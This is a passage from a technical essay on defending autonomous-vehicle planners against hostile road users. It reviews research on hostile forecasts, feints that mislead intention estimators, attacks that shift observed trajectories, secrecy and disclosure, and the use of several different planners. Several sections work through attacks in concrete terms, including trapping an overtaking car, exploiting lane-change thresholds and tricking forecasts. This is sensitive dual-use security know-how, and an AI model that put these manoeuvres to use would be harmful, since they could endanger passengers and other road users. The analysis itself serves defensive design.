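where s_other and s_car are the two positions at step h and H is the number of steps. The network meanwhile keeps pulling the trajectory back towards realistic motion. The result is a path that a person might plausibly take and that tends to end in a collision. The method needs no recordings of attacks, and it produces a different threat for each plan.

The planner then scores each plan by

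(1 − w) × average cost with ordinary forecasts + w × average cost with hostile forecasts

With w at 0.8, the planner uses two ordinary and eight hostile forecasts for each plan. It scores plans on factors including collisions, progress, comfort and the speed limit.

In the jaywalking test, a pedestrian standing at the roadside either runs or walks into the road. The car has to slow down for the runner, but it should speed up slightly and pass ahead of the walker, because slowing down would bring the car and the walker together with too little room to stop. In the red-light test, another vehicle drives through a red light and the car has to slow down. The simulator scores each drive from 0 to 100, with 0 for an at-fault collision, too little progress or leaving the drivable area. All the planners in the table use the same diffusion model, but only the last planner uses hostile forecasts.

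| How the planner scores a plan | Runner | Walker | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| Average over the worst half of forecasts | 68.3 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Worst forecast only | 91.9 | 49.0 | 86.5 |
| Average cost, no forecast collisions allowed | 74.4 | 92.8 | 78.7 |
| Average cost, up to 10% forecast collisions | 71.3 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| Ordinary and hostile forecasts mixed | 74.2 | 100.0 | 87.2 |

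Once Zhao and Soatto included a third test with other vehicles around the jaywalker, the mixed planner scored best overall, with 86.6 against the runner-up's 83.5. The ordinary forecasts matter as much as the hostile ones. When they raised w to 1, the jaywalking score fell from 87.1 to 62.1, below the 79.6 of a planner with no hostile forecasts.

An overall score averages the results for a running and a walking pedestrian, but an attacker can choose whichever the planner handles worse. He would run in front of the mixed planner, which then scores 74.2, and walk in front of the worst-forecast planner, which then scores 49.0. The planner that allows no forecast collisions scores 74.4 in its worse case, about the same as the mixed planner. With other vehicles present, the worst-forecast planner does slightly better than the mixed one, at 78.2 against 76.8. The mixed planner is a good compromise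 for streets with the occasional reckless pedestrian, but there is less evidence that it resists a deliberate attacker.

The jaywalkers and the red-light runner also followed scripts. They did not watch the car and adjust their behavior the way an attacker would, and none of them pretended to do one thing before doing another.

A weight of 0.8 is not an estimate that 80% of pedestrians are hostile. In the waiting example, that weight would put the cost of going at 800, and the car would never move. The mixed planner avoids this, probably because its costs are capped and its hostile forecasts must look realistic, so some plans remain safe even against them. An attacker who moves in a way that is rare in the training data may fall outside those forecasts too.

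*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) applies a diffusion model to a different danger, sensor errors. The model generates errors that would lead to a crash at a junction, and the planner avoids the resulting paths. The other driver behaves normally throughout, so the method does not address hostile driving.

### Interaction-aware planning and its double use

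In interaction-aware prediction, the forecast P(Y | X, u) depends on both the past motion X and the car's own plan u. The planner can then choose a motion partly for its effect on other road users.

In Börve and colleagues' lane-change test, an automated lorry had to reach a motorway exit through a gap that was too small unless the driver alongside slowed down. The researchers programmed that driver so that each metre the lorry gained on him multiplied the odds of his braking by about 2.7. If the chance starts at 50%, it rises to 73% after one metre and 88% after two. A planner that has learned this relationship can edge forward and expect the gap to open.

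An attacker can use the same relationship with a different goal. Suppose he wants a target to brake just beyond a bend, where the driver behind can't see it. He tries out several movements in the model, finds that drawing two metres ahead makes braking 88% likely, and does so at the bend. Only the cost function differs from the polite lane change. Improving an interaction model for negotiation therefore also makes it more useful to attackers.

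The attacker does need a model that fits his target. One trained on human drivers is of little use for predicting how a particular automated car reacts, although an automated car probably reacts more consistently than a person and so may be easier to model. *INTERACT* (2026) describes a planner that forecasts others' reactions to a starting plan and then refines the plan. The forecast is reliable only for plans close to the starting plan, so the software penalises large departures from it. An attacker's model of his target has the same limit, in addition to the errors that build up over a long chain of reactions.

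A target that relies on others to cooperate is vulnerable in another way. An attacker might slow down to open a gap, so that the target's forecast gives a 96% chance that he will let it in. The remaining 4% is within a 5% risk limit, so the target starts to change lanes. The attacker then accelerates when it is halfway across.

### Beliefs that a feint can change

A planner can guard against some surprises by keeping several explanations of another road user's behaviour and revising their probabilities as it watches. Benciolini, Wollherr and Leibold (2023), in *Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles by Estimating Intentions of Dynamic Obstacles*, do this for cyclists, pedestrians and vehicles. A cyclist approaching a junction might turn left, turn right or go straight on. For each intention, the software predicts the next position, compares it with the measured one and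 updates

new probability ∝ fit with the measurement × previous probability

The previous probability includes a small chance that the cyclist has changed his mind since the last measurement.

The planner keeps the car out of an ellipse around each predicted path, and shrinks the ellipse as the intention becomes less likely. In the simplest version, an intention with probability μ gets an ellipse whose half-length is

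(σ + l) √(−2 ln(1 − μ))

where σ is the uncertainty about the position and l allows for the size of the vehicles. With σ at 1 metre and l at 4 metres, the half-length is 10.7 metres for a probability of 90%, 2.3 metres for 10% and 1 metre for 2%. The ellipses for unlikely intentions are smaller than the vehicles themselves. Benciolini and colleagues intend this, because a car that gave every intention equal room would hardly move in a city.

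The cyclist can manipulate these probabilities with a feint. He rides straight and steadily until the probability of a left turn has fallen to 2% and the car moves into the space that a left turn would need. Then he turns. If each new measurement fits a turn three times as well as riding straight on, the probability climbs from 2% to 6%, 16%, 36% and 62%. At five measurements a second, it takes 0.8 seconds to pass 50%, and a car at 10 m/s covers 8 metres in that time. A cyclist who only wants to delay the car can instead drift left until the larger ellipse blocks the road.

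Designers can limit the damage by making the software always allow at least a 2% chance per measurement of switching to any intention. A long period of good behaviour then can't keep the probability of a turn close to zero. Benciolini and colleagues also describe a setting that gives unlikely intentions more weight than their probability. Taking the square root, for instance, turns 2% into 14% and extends the half-length from 1 metre to 2.8 metres. Both measures reduce progress somewhat in ordinary traffic.

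Planners can also keep track of how far to trust their own predictor. *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, from 2025, describes a planner that combines two costs:

ω × cost from the learned forecast + (1 − ω) × cost from a simpler fallback model

The weight ω reflects current trust in the learned forecast. This should help when traffic differs from what the predictor was trained on. A patient attacker could still raise ω by driving well at first, or drive erratically to make the car rely on the fallback model if that model is easier to exploit.

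### Planning against deception

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes feints in the planning problem. Ordinary backward reachability treats an encounter as a game over positions and speeds. *Deception Game* adds the car's beliefs, so the state is z = (x, b), where x describes the physical situation and b contains the probability of each explanation. The opponent's movements change both, and the software searches for the best reply to an opponent who may be trying to mislead it.

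If the opponent could do anything at any time, the car would be as cautious as a robust planner. Hu and colleagues therefore assume that he never acts in a way that the car considers too unlikely. In symbols, his available actions are

U(z) = all actions of every type θ for which b(θ) ≥ ε

The car leaves a type of road user out of its calculation when that type's probability drops below ε, a threshold the designers choose, and includes it again as soon as the probability recovers. Unlike Benciolini and colleagues' planner, the car plans for that return in advance.

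In the main example, an opponent is crossing the road and the car doesn't know whether they are on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that the rider stands on. A pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction across the road, while a Segway rider can reach 8 m/s but only in one direction. In one simulation, the opponent spent 4.4 seconds alternating between movements typical of a pedestrian and those typical of a Segway rider, to hide which one they were. The car then steered left to expose the feint. To block it, the opponent had to move in the direction that a Segway rider couldn't, which showed that they were on foot. The car then turned right and passed in front of them.

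The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated encounters in which the car hit the opponent or left the road.

| Opponent | Plans for the likeliest type | Drops unlikely types | Guards against all types | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, within the assumption | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Deceptive, breaking the assumption | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Heading for a goal, with some randomness | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

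The gain is large when a deceptive opponent behaves as assumed, and the car also usually gets through. Only 5.9% of its runs failed or timed out, compared with 84.6% for the planner that guarded against all types of opponent.

The second row matters more for security. Opponents who took actions that the car's planner had excluded as too unlikely caused a failure in more than a third of encounters, and an attacker is free to choose such actions. Lowering the threshold ε would cover more of the attacker's options and make the car more cautious. At zero, the car would guard against every opponent type all the time.

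The planner that guarded against all types could still fail, as it did in 22.3% of runs, because Hu and colleagues trained the planners by trial and error, which doesn't guarantee safety. They used this method because the problem had 18 dimensions, too many to solve exactly. In a simplified version that they could solve accurately, the fully cautious planner never failed. The Deception Game planner also never failed as long as its assumption about the opponent held, and it finished in 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for the fully cautious planner. When the opponent broke that assumption, the Deception Game planner failed in 3.3% of runs.

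Hu and colleagues also tested the method with a large neural predictor at one intersection from Waymo's recordings. An oncoming car suddenly turned left and then slowed to block the way. The Deception Game car had already slowed slightly and got past without the abrupt swerves of the fully cautious planner. A planner that only recalculated its path from each new forecast crashed. A test at one intersection is not enough to show how well the approach would work across a city.

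### Turning forecasts into bounded regions

Worst-case planners need bounded regions to avoid, which most learned forecasts don't provide. A bell curve gives every point on the map some probability, however small, so a car that had to avoid every possible point would have nowhere to go. Paparusso, Kousik and colleagues (2024), in *ZAPP! Zonotope Agreement of Prediction and Planning for Continuous-Time Collision Avoidance*, convert the forecast into regions that a planner can avoid.

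The software takes the bell curve for each road user and draws an ellipse that contains a chosen share of the probability. It then replaces the ellipse with a zonotope, a symmetrical polygon defined by a centre and a few line segments, because computers can quickly check whether two zonotopes overlap. Finally, it stretches each zonotope towards the ones before and after it. Without this step, a plan could look safe at every instant the software checks and still cross another road user's path in between. Two cars driving towards each other at 20 m/s each get 20 metres closer in half a second, which is enough to pass through each other between checks.

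The chosen share determines the size of the region. If a forecast position has an uncertainty of 1 metre in every direction, a region containing 95% of the probability has a radius of 2.4 metres, and one containing 99.9% has a radius of 3.7 metres. If a road user behaves as forecast, a planner that stays outside the larger region will avoid them 99.9% of the time. That percentage does not apply to somebody who is aiming for the remaining 0.1%. The polygon representing the region has a hard edge, but people can cross it, whereas they can leave a reachable set only by breaking the limits that the designers set.

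In the experiments, Paparusso and colleagues guided a simulated robot down a hallway among ten moving obstacles. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a crash.

| Planner | Crashes |
|---|---|
| ZAPP | 3.3% |
| ZAPP, predictor trained on different behaviour | 13.3% |
| ZAPP, forecasts not updated as the plan changes | 53.3% |
| Earlier method that checks only separate instants | 30.0% |
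| Earlier method, predictor trained on different behaviour | 46.7% |

The third row shows how much interaction-aware forecasts can help. The second row is the closest to an attack. Its obstacles weren't hostile and only moved by different rules from those in the training data, but the crash rate rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. All the percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 runs per planner, so that increase may be only three crashes.

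To save time, ZAPP considered only the three nearest obstacles in these tests, and only the two most likely manoeuvres for each. An attacker's third most likely manoeuvre therefore gets no region, however large the designers make the others. The stretched polygons are also approximations, and Paparusso and colleagues present strict guarantees as a possible extension. Each plan took 4.3 seconds on average to calculate, although the planner is meant to run twice a second. The researchers expect optimised code to close that gap.

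### Measuring how hard a planner is to defeat

A planner can pass a fixed set of tests because nobody chose them to defeat it. Molina-Markham and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, propose measuring how much effort an attacker needs to find a successful attack. Their tool, PARAPET, uses what they call probabilistic trust models. The tester specifies what the attacker knows and can do, how the protection works, what counts as safe behaviour, and how much each observation should change confidence that the planner is behaving safely. A search program then takes the attacker's role.

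They demonstrated it on altered stop signs rather than on other road users' movements. The attacker could choose the strength of a printed pattern and the sign's height and tilt. One protection compared the results of two image-recognition programs with satellite positioning and a map, and alerted the driver if they disagreed. The other protection never gave an alert. The two scored about the same on some of the altered signs, so testing on only those signs would not have shown that the first protection worked better.

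The search made 150 attempts against the working protection, with each simulation taking about an hour, and found no sign that caused unsafe behaviour. This suggests that such signs are hard to find, but it doesn't prove that the protection is safe. If 1% of all possible signs caused unsafe behaviour, 150 random attempts would still miss them all 22% of the time. A guided search should do better than a random one, though nobody knows by how much.

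For an interaction attack, the tester would vary the attacker's timing, speed and distance from the target instead of the sign's height and tilt. The attacker would also need to be able to react to the target during the search, so each attempt would be a sequence of choices rather than a single setting. The result would depend heavily on what the tester assumes the attacker knows.

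## Keeping the planning method secret

If an attack depends on what the attacker knows about the planner, the manufacturer could try to keep him ignorant. Secrecy is attractive because it costs nothing on the road. The car brakes no earlier, leaves no larger gaps and forecasts ordinary traffic as accurately as before. The argument for it has three premises:

1. An attacker must forecast how the target will react.
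2. To make that forecast, he must know how the target's planner works.
3. The manufacturer can keep that knowledge from him.

If all three are true, secrecy prevents interaction attacks. Fossa and colleagues argue that anyone who knows how a system works can game it, but they don't conclude that designers should hide the workings. Their overtaking simulation gives a reason to doubt that hiding them would be enough, because the attack is the same whether the attacker knows the target's timetable or has predicted it from data.

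The first premise is true of a saboteur who has to bring a car to a particular place at a particular moment. It is less true of a prankster, who can try something, see what the car does and try again. Someone who stands in front of a stationary car hardly needs to predict what it will do.

### What an outsider can learn by watching

The second premise is ambiguous, because knowing how a planner works can mean knowing its code and settings, as an engineer does, or knowing how the car behaves, as a neighbour might from seeing it at the same corner every morning. The neighbour's knowledge is enough to predict what the car will do there, and a company can't withhold it from people who share the road with its cars.

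The cruise control formula from the discussion of vehicle lines shows how an observer could get from one kind of knowledge to the other:

a = k_p (gap − h v) + k_v (v_ahead − v)

Suppose he guesses that a car follows a formula of this form but doesn't know the three constants. He first sees it hold a steady 20 m/s, 20 metres behind another car. Its acceleration is zero, so the gap must equal h × v, which makes h 1 second. The car ahead then slows to 18 m/s, and before the gap has changed, the follower brakes at 1 m/s². The speed difference is 2 m/s, so k_v is 0.5. On another occasion both cars are travelling at 18 m/s with a gap of 14 metres, which is 4 metres too short. The follower again brakes at 1 m/s², so k_p is 0.25.

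If the observer calculates the braking from two speed readings half a second apart, each typically wrong by 0.1 m/s, his estimate of k_v will typically be off by 0.14, or 28%. Averaging 25 independent measurements reduces the error to about 6%.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues did something similar with real cars. To judge whether the seven cruise controls were string stable, they fitted equations to recordings of each car following another. They treated each system as a black box, so they did not need the manufacturers' code.

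*Sneak Attack against Mobile Robotic Networks under Formation Control* describes a hostile use of the same idea. A robot outside a group, with no access to the group's systems or knowledge of its dynamics, observes only part of the group's movement and learns how the members respond to one another. It then replaces one of them and ruins the group's coordination. Robots that hold a formation probably follow simpler rules than a car driving through a city, so this is weak evidence about how accurately anyone could copy a robotaxi's planner.

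An attacker needs only one reaction that they can trigger reliably, so they don't have to copy the whole planner. A complete copy would be very hard to make. If the planner's choices depended on ten features of the scene, each with five distinguishable values, there would be almost 10 million combinations, and an observer would never see most of them. The planner may also change with the next software update.

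In Apollo's lane-change check, for example, the car gave up its lane change if a follower was slightly too far to one side. A follower has about 75 centimetres of sideways room within a 3.6-metre lane. An attacker can see whether the target changes lanes in each encounter, so testing four well-chosen positions would locate the threshold to within 5 centimetres. Secrecy helps before this testing begins, because an outsider has no obvious reason to suspect that the follower's sideways position matters, whereas Wan and colleagues could look for such conditions in the source code.

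The table compares four attacks described earlier.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Can an outsider observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping out in front of a car | That it stops for people | Yes, at any crossing |
| Blocking a lane change from behind | That a nearby follower counts as an obstacle | Yes, but he may not think to look |
| Trapping an overtaking car | When it will switch between accelerating and braking | Yes, if it keeps to a fixed timetable |
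| Misleading a forecast with small shifts | The predictor's parameters, or its answers to many queries | No, although an attack on a substitute model may carry over |

Secrecy therefore protects least against people stepping into the road, which they already do, and most against precisely calculated manoeuvres, which nobody is known to have used in traffic.

A company can't hide that its cars stop for people, and wouldn't want to, because passengers and regulators wouldn't accept a car that might not. But a pedestrian can't easily observe how rarely the braking fails. If he sees cars stop 1,000 times in a row, he can be 95% confident only that they fail less than about 3 times in 1,000. Millard-Ball's pedestrian, who steps out only if the risk is below 1 in 100,000, would have to see about 300,000 stops without a failure to be equally confident. A company's published safety record could give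 him that confidence much sooner. Publishing the record therefore makes exploitation easier, but it would be hard to justify hiding a good record just to keep pedestrians afraid.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, published a list of requirements for military ciphers in *La Cryptographie militaire*. One was that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key has to stay secret, a short piece of information, such as a number, that the correspondents can change whenever they like. Security engineers call this requirement Kerckhoffs's principle.

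The practical reason is that many people have to know a design and replacing it is slow, whereas two correspondents can replace a stolen key in minutes. A key can also be very hard to guess. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a billion billion keys a second, someone who knew the design but had no shortcut would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

Kerckhoffs's warning applies to driving software too. Employees and suppliers know parts of the design, and employees change jobs. Hamon (2021), in slides on cybersecurity, lists "model theft" among the risks to AI in autonomous driving. The third premise of the argument for secrecy is therefore doubtful even for the code. And a company whose planner leaks would have to repeat its safety tests before issuing a new one.

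His remedy is much harder to apply to a planner, which has no obvious key. The manufacturer could treat the planner's settings as the key and change them often. But if a car's following gap has to lie between 1 and 2 seconds, in steps of a tenth, there are only 11 possible values, and anyone who watches the car for a minute can measure the one in use. Unlike a message encrypted with a good cipher, a car's motion reveals the settings that serve as its key.

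The nearest equivalent to a key is a number that the car draws at random for each manoeuvre. Suppose the target in the overtaking simulation chose the length of each phase at random between 2 and 6 seconds. Somebody who had read all its code would still have only a one-in-four chance of picking the right one-second window for the next switch. That would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, but it works only where several choices are about equally safe. A car should not decide at random whether to brake for a child, and braking is the reaction that pranksters exploit.

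A company can follow the principle and still keep its design secret. Attackers then need more time to work out the planner from the outside, and the company can use that time to find and fix flaws. The delay is longest for attacks that need detailed knowledge, but the people who would attempt those are also the most likely to have the money to buy a car and the engineers to study it.

### Who else needs the information

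A driver behind an automated car has to predict its reactions, just as an attacker does. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, argue that such a car can be safe only if other road users can predict what it will do, and that its manufacturer or operator may be liable if they can't. They cite a study by Goodall in which automated vehicles were hit from behind 4.8 times as often as human-driven ones. Goodall thought that where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions had probably contributed. Making this behaviour harder to predict, to frustrate attackers, could cause more crashes than it prevented.

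After a crash, an injured person may need to know why the vehicle chose one action over another. Reed and colleagues expect claimants to ask for the operating settings and algorithms that led to that choice. They also want governments, with advice from citizens, to define the "ethical goal functions" that automated vehicles use to weigh outcomes when traffic rules are insufficient. Manufacturers could still design their planners differently, but some of the planners' goals would be public from the start.

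Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, make the broadest case for openness. They belonged to an expert group advising the European Commission, and their 20 recommendations are principles rather than law. They want crash investigators and researchers to have access to data on collisions and near-collisions. Independent bodies that include representatives of consumers or users should audit the algorithms. Manufacturers should be able to explain the logic behind sensitive decisions to the public, and each explanation should suit the recipient's expertise.

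Counterfactual explanations, which they favour, would be especially useful to an attacker. These describe what would have had to be different for the car to act differently. For example, when Apollo stopped for boxes on either side of its lane, a counterfactual explanation would be that it would have driven on if it had calculated 21 centimetres more free width. An investigator needs that figure to see that the planner stopped for an empty lane, but Wan and colleagues' search tool used the same figure to guide its search for an attack.

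Withholding such explanations would harm security as well as fairness. Outside researchers could find and patch flaws in Apollo because its code was open. If a secret planner has similar flaws, only the company's staff can search the code for them, but any road user can still encounter them by chance.

### Telling the regulator but not the public

The law already separates what a manufacturer must publish from what it must show to officials. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, requires the manufacturer to give the approval authority a formal description of the system. The manufacturer may keep more sensitive material on its own premises but must let the authority inspect it. The regulation is public, and it fixes some of the behaviour an attacker would want to know. At 60 km/h, for instance, the car must normally stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about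 27 metres, behind the vehicle ahead.

In the United States, a federal order from 2021, amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency publishes data from the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold details such as the software version and the description of what happened. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and sets penalties for companies that withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. None of these rules requires a company to publish its planner.

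Confidential disclosure of this kind could meet most of the competing needs. Investigators and approval authorities would see the code, the settings and the recordings. The public would learn what the cars do in ordinary situations, how often they crash, and what the auditors concluded. Bonnefon and colleagues' principle of solidarity similarly calls for appropriate safety agencies to share data about deaths and injuries. Their idea of matching explanations to what each audience can understand is less helpful, because a security rule would have to be based on what people might do with the information, and a capable attacker understands a great deal.

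Sharing the code also makes a leak more likely. If ten organisations hold it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10% in a year and about 40% over five years. This risk is a strong objection to sharing if the car's safety depends on secrecy, but a weaker one if the manufacturer has followed Kerckhoffs's advice and designed the planner assuming that attackers will eventually learn how it works.

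A regulator may also have too few specialists to find the flaws that a determined attacker would find. It could give vetted outside researchers the same confidential access, on condition that they report flaws to the manufacturer first and publish them after a fixed delay. Manufacturers would need enough time to test a repair, since a hasty change to a safety margin might cause crashes. But a very long delay would leave passengers exposed to anyone who had discovered the same flaw by watching the cars.

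## Giving vehicles different planning methods

A manufacturer can also accept that attackers will learn how its planner works, and try to make that knowledge less useful. Algorithmic diversity means using different planning methods or settings, so that an attack built for one vehicle may fail on another. Manufacturers can write different software, so two cars on the same street react differently. One car can run several planners and compare their outputs. A planner can also randomly vary its timing and thresholds, so the same car reacts differently from one encounter to the next.

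### Different software in different cars

Suppose that five planners are equally common. An attack succeeds 90% of the time against the planner its maker had in mind and 20% of the time against each of the other four (the figures are invented). Against a car picked at random, it succeeds with probability

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

If every car used the vulnerable planner, the figure would be 90%, so using different planners more than halves the risk to a randomly chosen car.

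Mixing planning methods does much less against an attacker who keeps trying. Over ten independent tries on random cars, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.66¹⁰, or about 98%. An attacker who can recognise the right model only has to wait for one, and then has a 90% chance of success again. This is easy when each manufacturer has its own planner, because the car's badge identifies it. If one company spread five planners over identical cars, the attacker would first have to watch how each car reacts.

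Using different planners helps most when somebody attacks many cars at once. If a group tried the same manoeuvre on 1,000 cars in one morning, it would succeed against about 340 instead of 900. This assumes the attack works 20% of the time on the other planners. If it worked 70% of the time on them, it would succeed against 740 cars.

### How well attacks carry over

Zhang and colleagues computed misleading trajectories against each of three predictors and tested them on the other two. The forecasts got worse in 90.25% of cases, counting any increase in error, however small. On average, the errors were between 15.5% and 64.7% of those on the original predictor. The attacks transferred least well to Trajectron++, at about 16%, possibly because it uses more features of a vehicle's motion than the other two.

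In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) found much stronger effects at German roundabouts. The table gives the average error, in metres, of the best of six forecasts when attacks shift observed positions by up to 25 centimetres. All three predictors learned from the same roundabout recordings.

| Predictor | No attack | Attack built for ADAPT | Attack built for AutoBot | Attack built for Wayformer |
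|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 1.82 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.48 | 14.48 | 14.48 |
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 10.21 | 10.19 | 10.18 |

The researchers conclude that an attacker may not need the target's own predictor, because one trained on similar data could be enough. But AutoBot's error is about 14.5 metres whichever predictor the attack was designed for, and it barely changes when the permitted shift grows to a metre. This is strange, because an attack on one predictor's particular weakness should work best on that predictor. The errors may instead come from something that all the altered trajectories share, such as the smoothing that keeps them drivable. That would still weaken the case for diversity, since two different networks failed badly on the same unusual input.

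Attacks built for the other two barely affected ADAPT. But if its slightly lower accuracy in normal traffic is acceptable, this supports putting ADAPT in every car more than it supports mixing the three.

Whole manoeuvres also seem to carry over from one driving system to another. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated cut-ins, tailgating and blocking manoeuvres and turned them into realistic camera video. They tested four driving systems that use neural networks to plan a path from camera images. The average share of planned paths that hit something rose from at most 0.3% in ordinary scenes to between 1% and 7% in the generated ones. Many of the scenes that made one system fail also made the other three fail.

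Their search rewarded close encounters, and they used a driving system only afterwards, to select scenes. The result therefore shows that situations hard for one system are often hard for others, and that an attacker can find some of them without studying a planner. The systems planned from each moment of the video but never carried out their plans, so some of the collisions might not have happened on the road.

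*Off the Rails* (2026), a study of attacks on camera images, suggests the opposite. Its patterns of altered pixels almost never carried over between differently built planners, and only partly within one family. These attacks tamper with the car's input, which may explain the difference. A pixel pattern can exploit the quirks of one network, but every planner has to deal with a real car that cuts in.

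### Programs that fail together

Putting several planners in one car applies an old idea from software engineering called N-version programming. Separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a million cases.

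The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, with each student working separately from the same specification. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

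Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, but in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed on the same input. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases.

In a million tests, a program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, both would be expected to fail on the same test 0.3 times. In fact, the Californian program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginian one failed on. Some shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

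Knight and Leveson warned against generalising from one small program, and did not conclude that the method was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI tools in three programming languages. It reported 429 joint failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

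Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. It removed mistakes made by only one program in a group, but not those shared by two or more. In random testing, 419 failures in a million is a small number, but an attacker who discovers the shared mistake can trigger it every time.

Planners are also harder to combine than these programs, because two good planners rarely return the same trajectory. If one would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average of their trajectories hits it. Suppose a car runs three planners and uses a vote only to decide whether to brake. Each planner has a 20% chance of braking needlessly in response to a feint and a 1% chance of missing a real danger, and the planners' errors are independent.

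| The car brakes if | Needless stop after a feint | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| Its only planner says so | 20% | 1% |
| Any of three says so | 49% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three say so | 10% | 0.03% |
| All three say so | 0.8% | 3% |

A designer who worries about collisions will let any one planner stop the car, which more than doubles a prankster's chances of stopping it. Existing systems also tend to favour stopping. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals that turn red whenever two programs disagree. If a car stopped whenever its planners disagreed, an attacker could also stop it by causing a disagreement. If the planners share weaknesses, the results in every row of the table move closer to those in the first, and the car gains little from having three planners.

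### Why different planners yield alike

Planners also share something like a specification, because traffic law requires all of them to give way at the same places and safety standards set the same minimum gaps.

Stopping distance also limits how much planners can differ. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 21 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 60 metres ahead, one planner can start braking almost three seconds later than another and both will stop in time. At 25 metres, they can differ by only 0.3 seconds. Planners can therefore differ least when the danger is close, which is also when their reactions are easiest to exploit.

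In the five-planner example, a pedestrian who steps out and leaves enough room to brake will make all five vehicles stop, so the average and the maximum are both close to 100%. Diversity can protect vehicles only in situations where different planners could reasonably act differently, such as when to change lanes or whether to try to overtake again.

### An overtaking car with no timetable

In Fossa and colleagues' overtaking simulation, the target, vehicle B, had such a choice but switched between accelerating and braking every 4 seconds. The attacker, A, could therefore trap it by easing off a second before each switch. B could instead pick a random length between 2 and 6 seconds for each phase, as in the discussion of secrecy.

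A wrong guess now costs the attacker dearly. If A eases off for a second while B goes on accelerating at 4 m/s², A ends up about 3 m/s slower. It cannot accelerate harder than B, so B gains the 6 metres it needs about a second and a half later. (This is a calculation from the published limits, ignoring the top speed, and not a simulation.)

A would do better to copy B's last observed acceleration instead of guessing. In the original simulation, B escaped an attacker that did this only because B's controls could switch slightly faster than A's. An attacker with quicker controls could copy B without any forecast, and random timing wouldn't help B at all.

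Random phases also hinder B itself. If B and a copying attacker start level while both are braking hard, B needs a little over four seconds of acceleration to get 6 metres ahead. When phases last between 2 and 6 seconds, only about 40% are long enough. Phases of 4 to 8 seconds would be long enough, but B would have time for only two or three before the oncoming vehicle arrived.

Random thresholds are usually less useful than random timing, because an attacker can overshoot a threshold without penalty, whereas an attack that depends on timing fails if it comes too early or too late. For example, Apollo gave up a lane change if a follower came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the next lane. If the software drew that limit at random from between 2.3 and 2.5 metres, the follower could drift 20 centimetres further and be inside the limit every time.

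The random noise in Schumann and colleagues' smoothing defence is no substitute for giving vehicles different planning methods, because it makes the car's forecasts more stable but does little to make its behaviour unpredictable.

### What diversity costs

Shape of Code puts the cost of producing N independent versions of a program at about N times the cost of one. AI tools have made writing the code much cheaper, but each planner still needs its own tests and approval, and each gets less experience on the road. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a month and one planner has a fault that appears once in that distance. The company would expect to see the fault after about a month if every car used that planner, but after about five months if five planners shared the miles equally. With five planners, though, the fault would affect only a fifth of the cars.

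Using several planners also lets an attacker who can tell the cars apart target the weakest one, so it is worthwhile only if each planner would be acceptable alone. If the best available attacks on five planners succeed 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90% of the time, this attacker will choose cars with the last planner. The company would be safer against him with the first planner in every car.

Unpredictable planning also harms honest road users. People cope with differences between human drivers, but it is harder to cope with a car that does different things in the same situation for no visible reason. Suppose a driver is waiting behind an automated car at a junction. A gap opens, he expects the car to go, and he looks sideways at the traffic as he pulls away. If the car has drawn a random delay of 1.5 seconds and he accelerates at 2 m/s², he moves more than two metres in that time and probably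 hits it.

A detail is therefore a good one to vary if nearby people don't rely on it, every permitted value is safe, and the attacker has to guess it correctly. The table shows whether some reactions that attackers might exploit meet these conditions.

| Detail | Do nearby people rely on it? | Would varying it hinder an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a person in the road | Yes | Only by making the car dangerous |
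| Delay before moving off at a junction | Yes, especially the driver behind | Somewhat |
| Sideways limit for a lane change | Hardly | Very little, because he can overshoot it |
| New route after an obstruction | No | Yes, if he is waiting at a particular place |
| How long a blocked car waits before it calls for help | No | Yes, if he needs a known amount of time |

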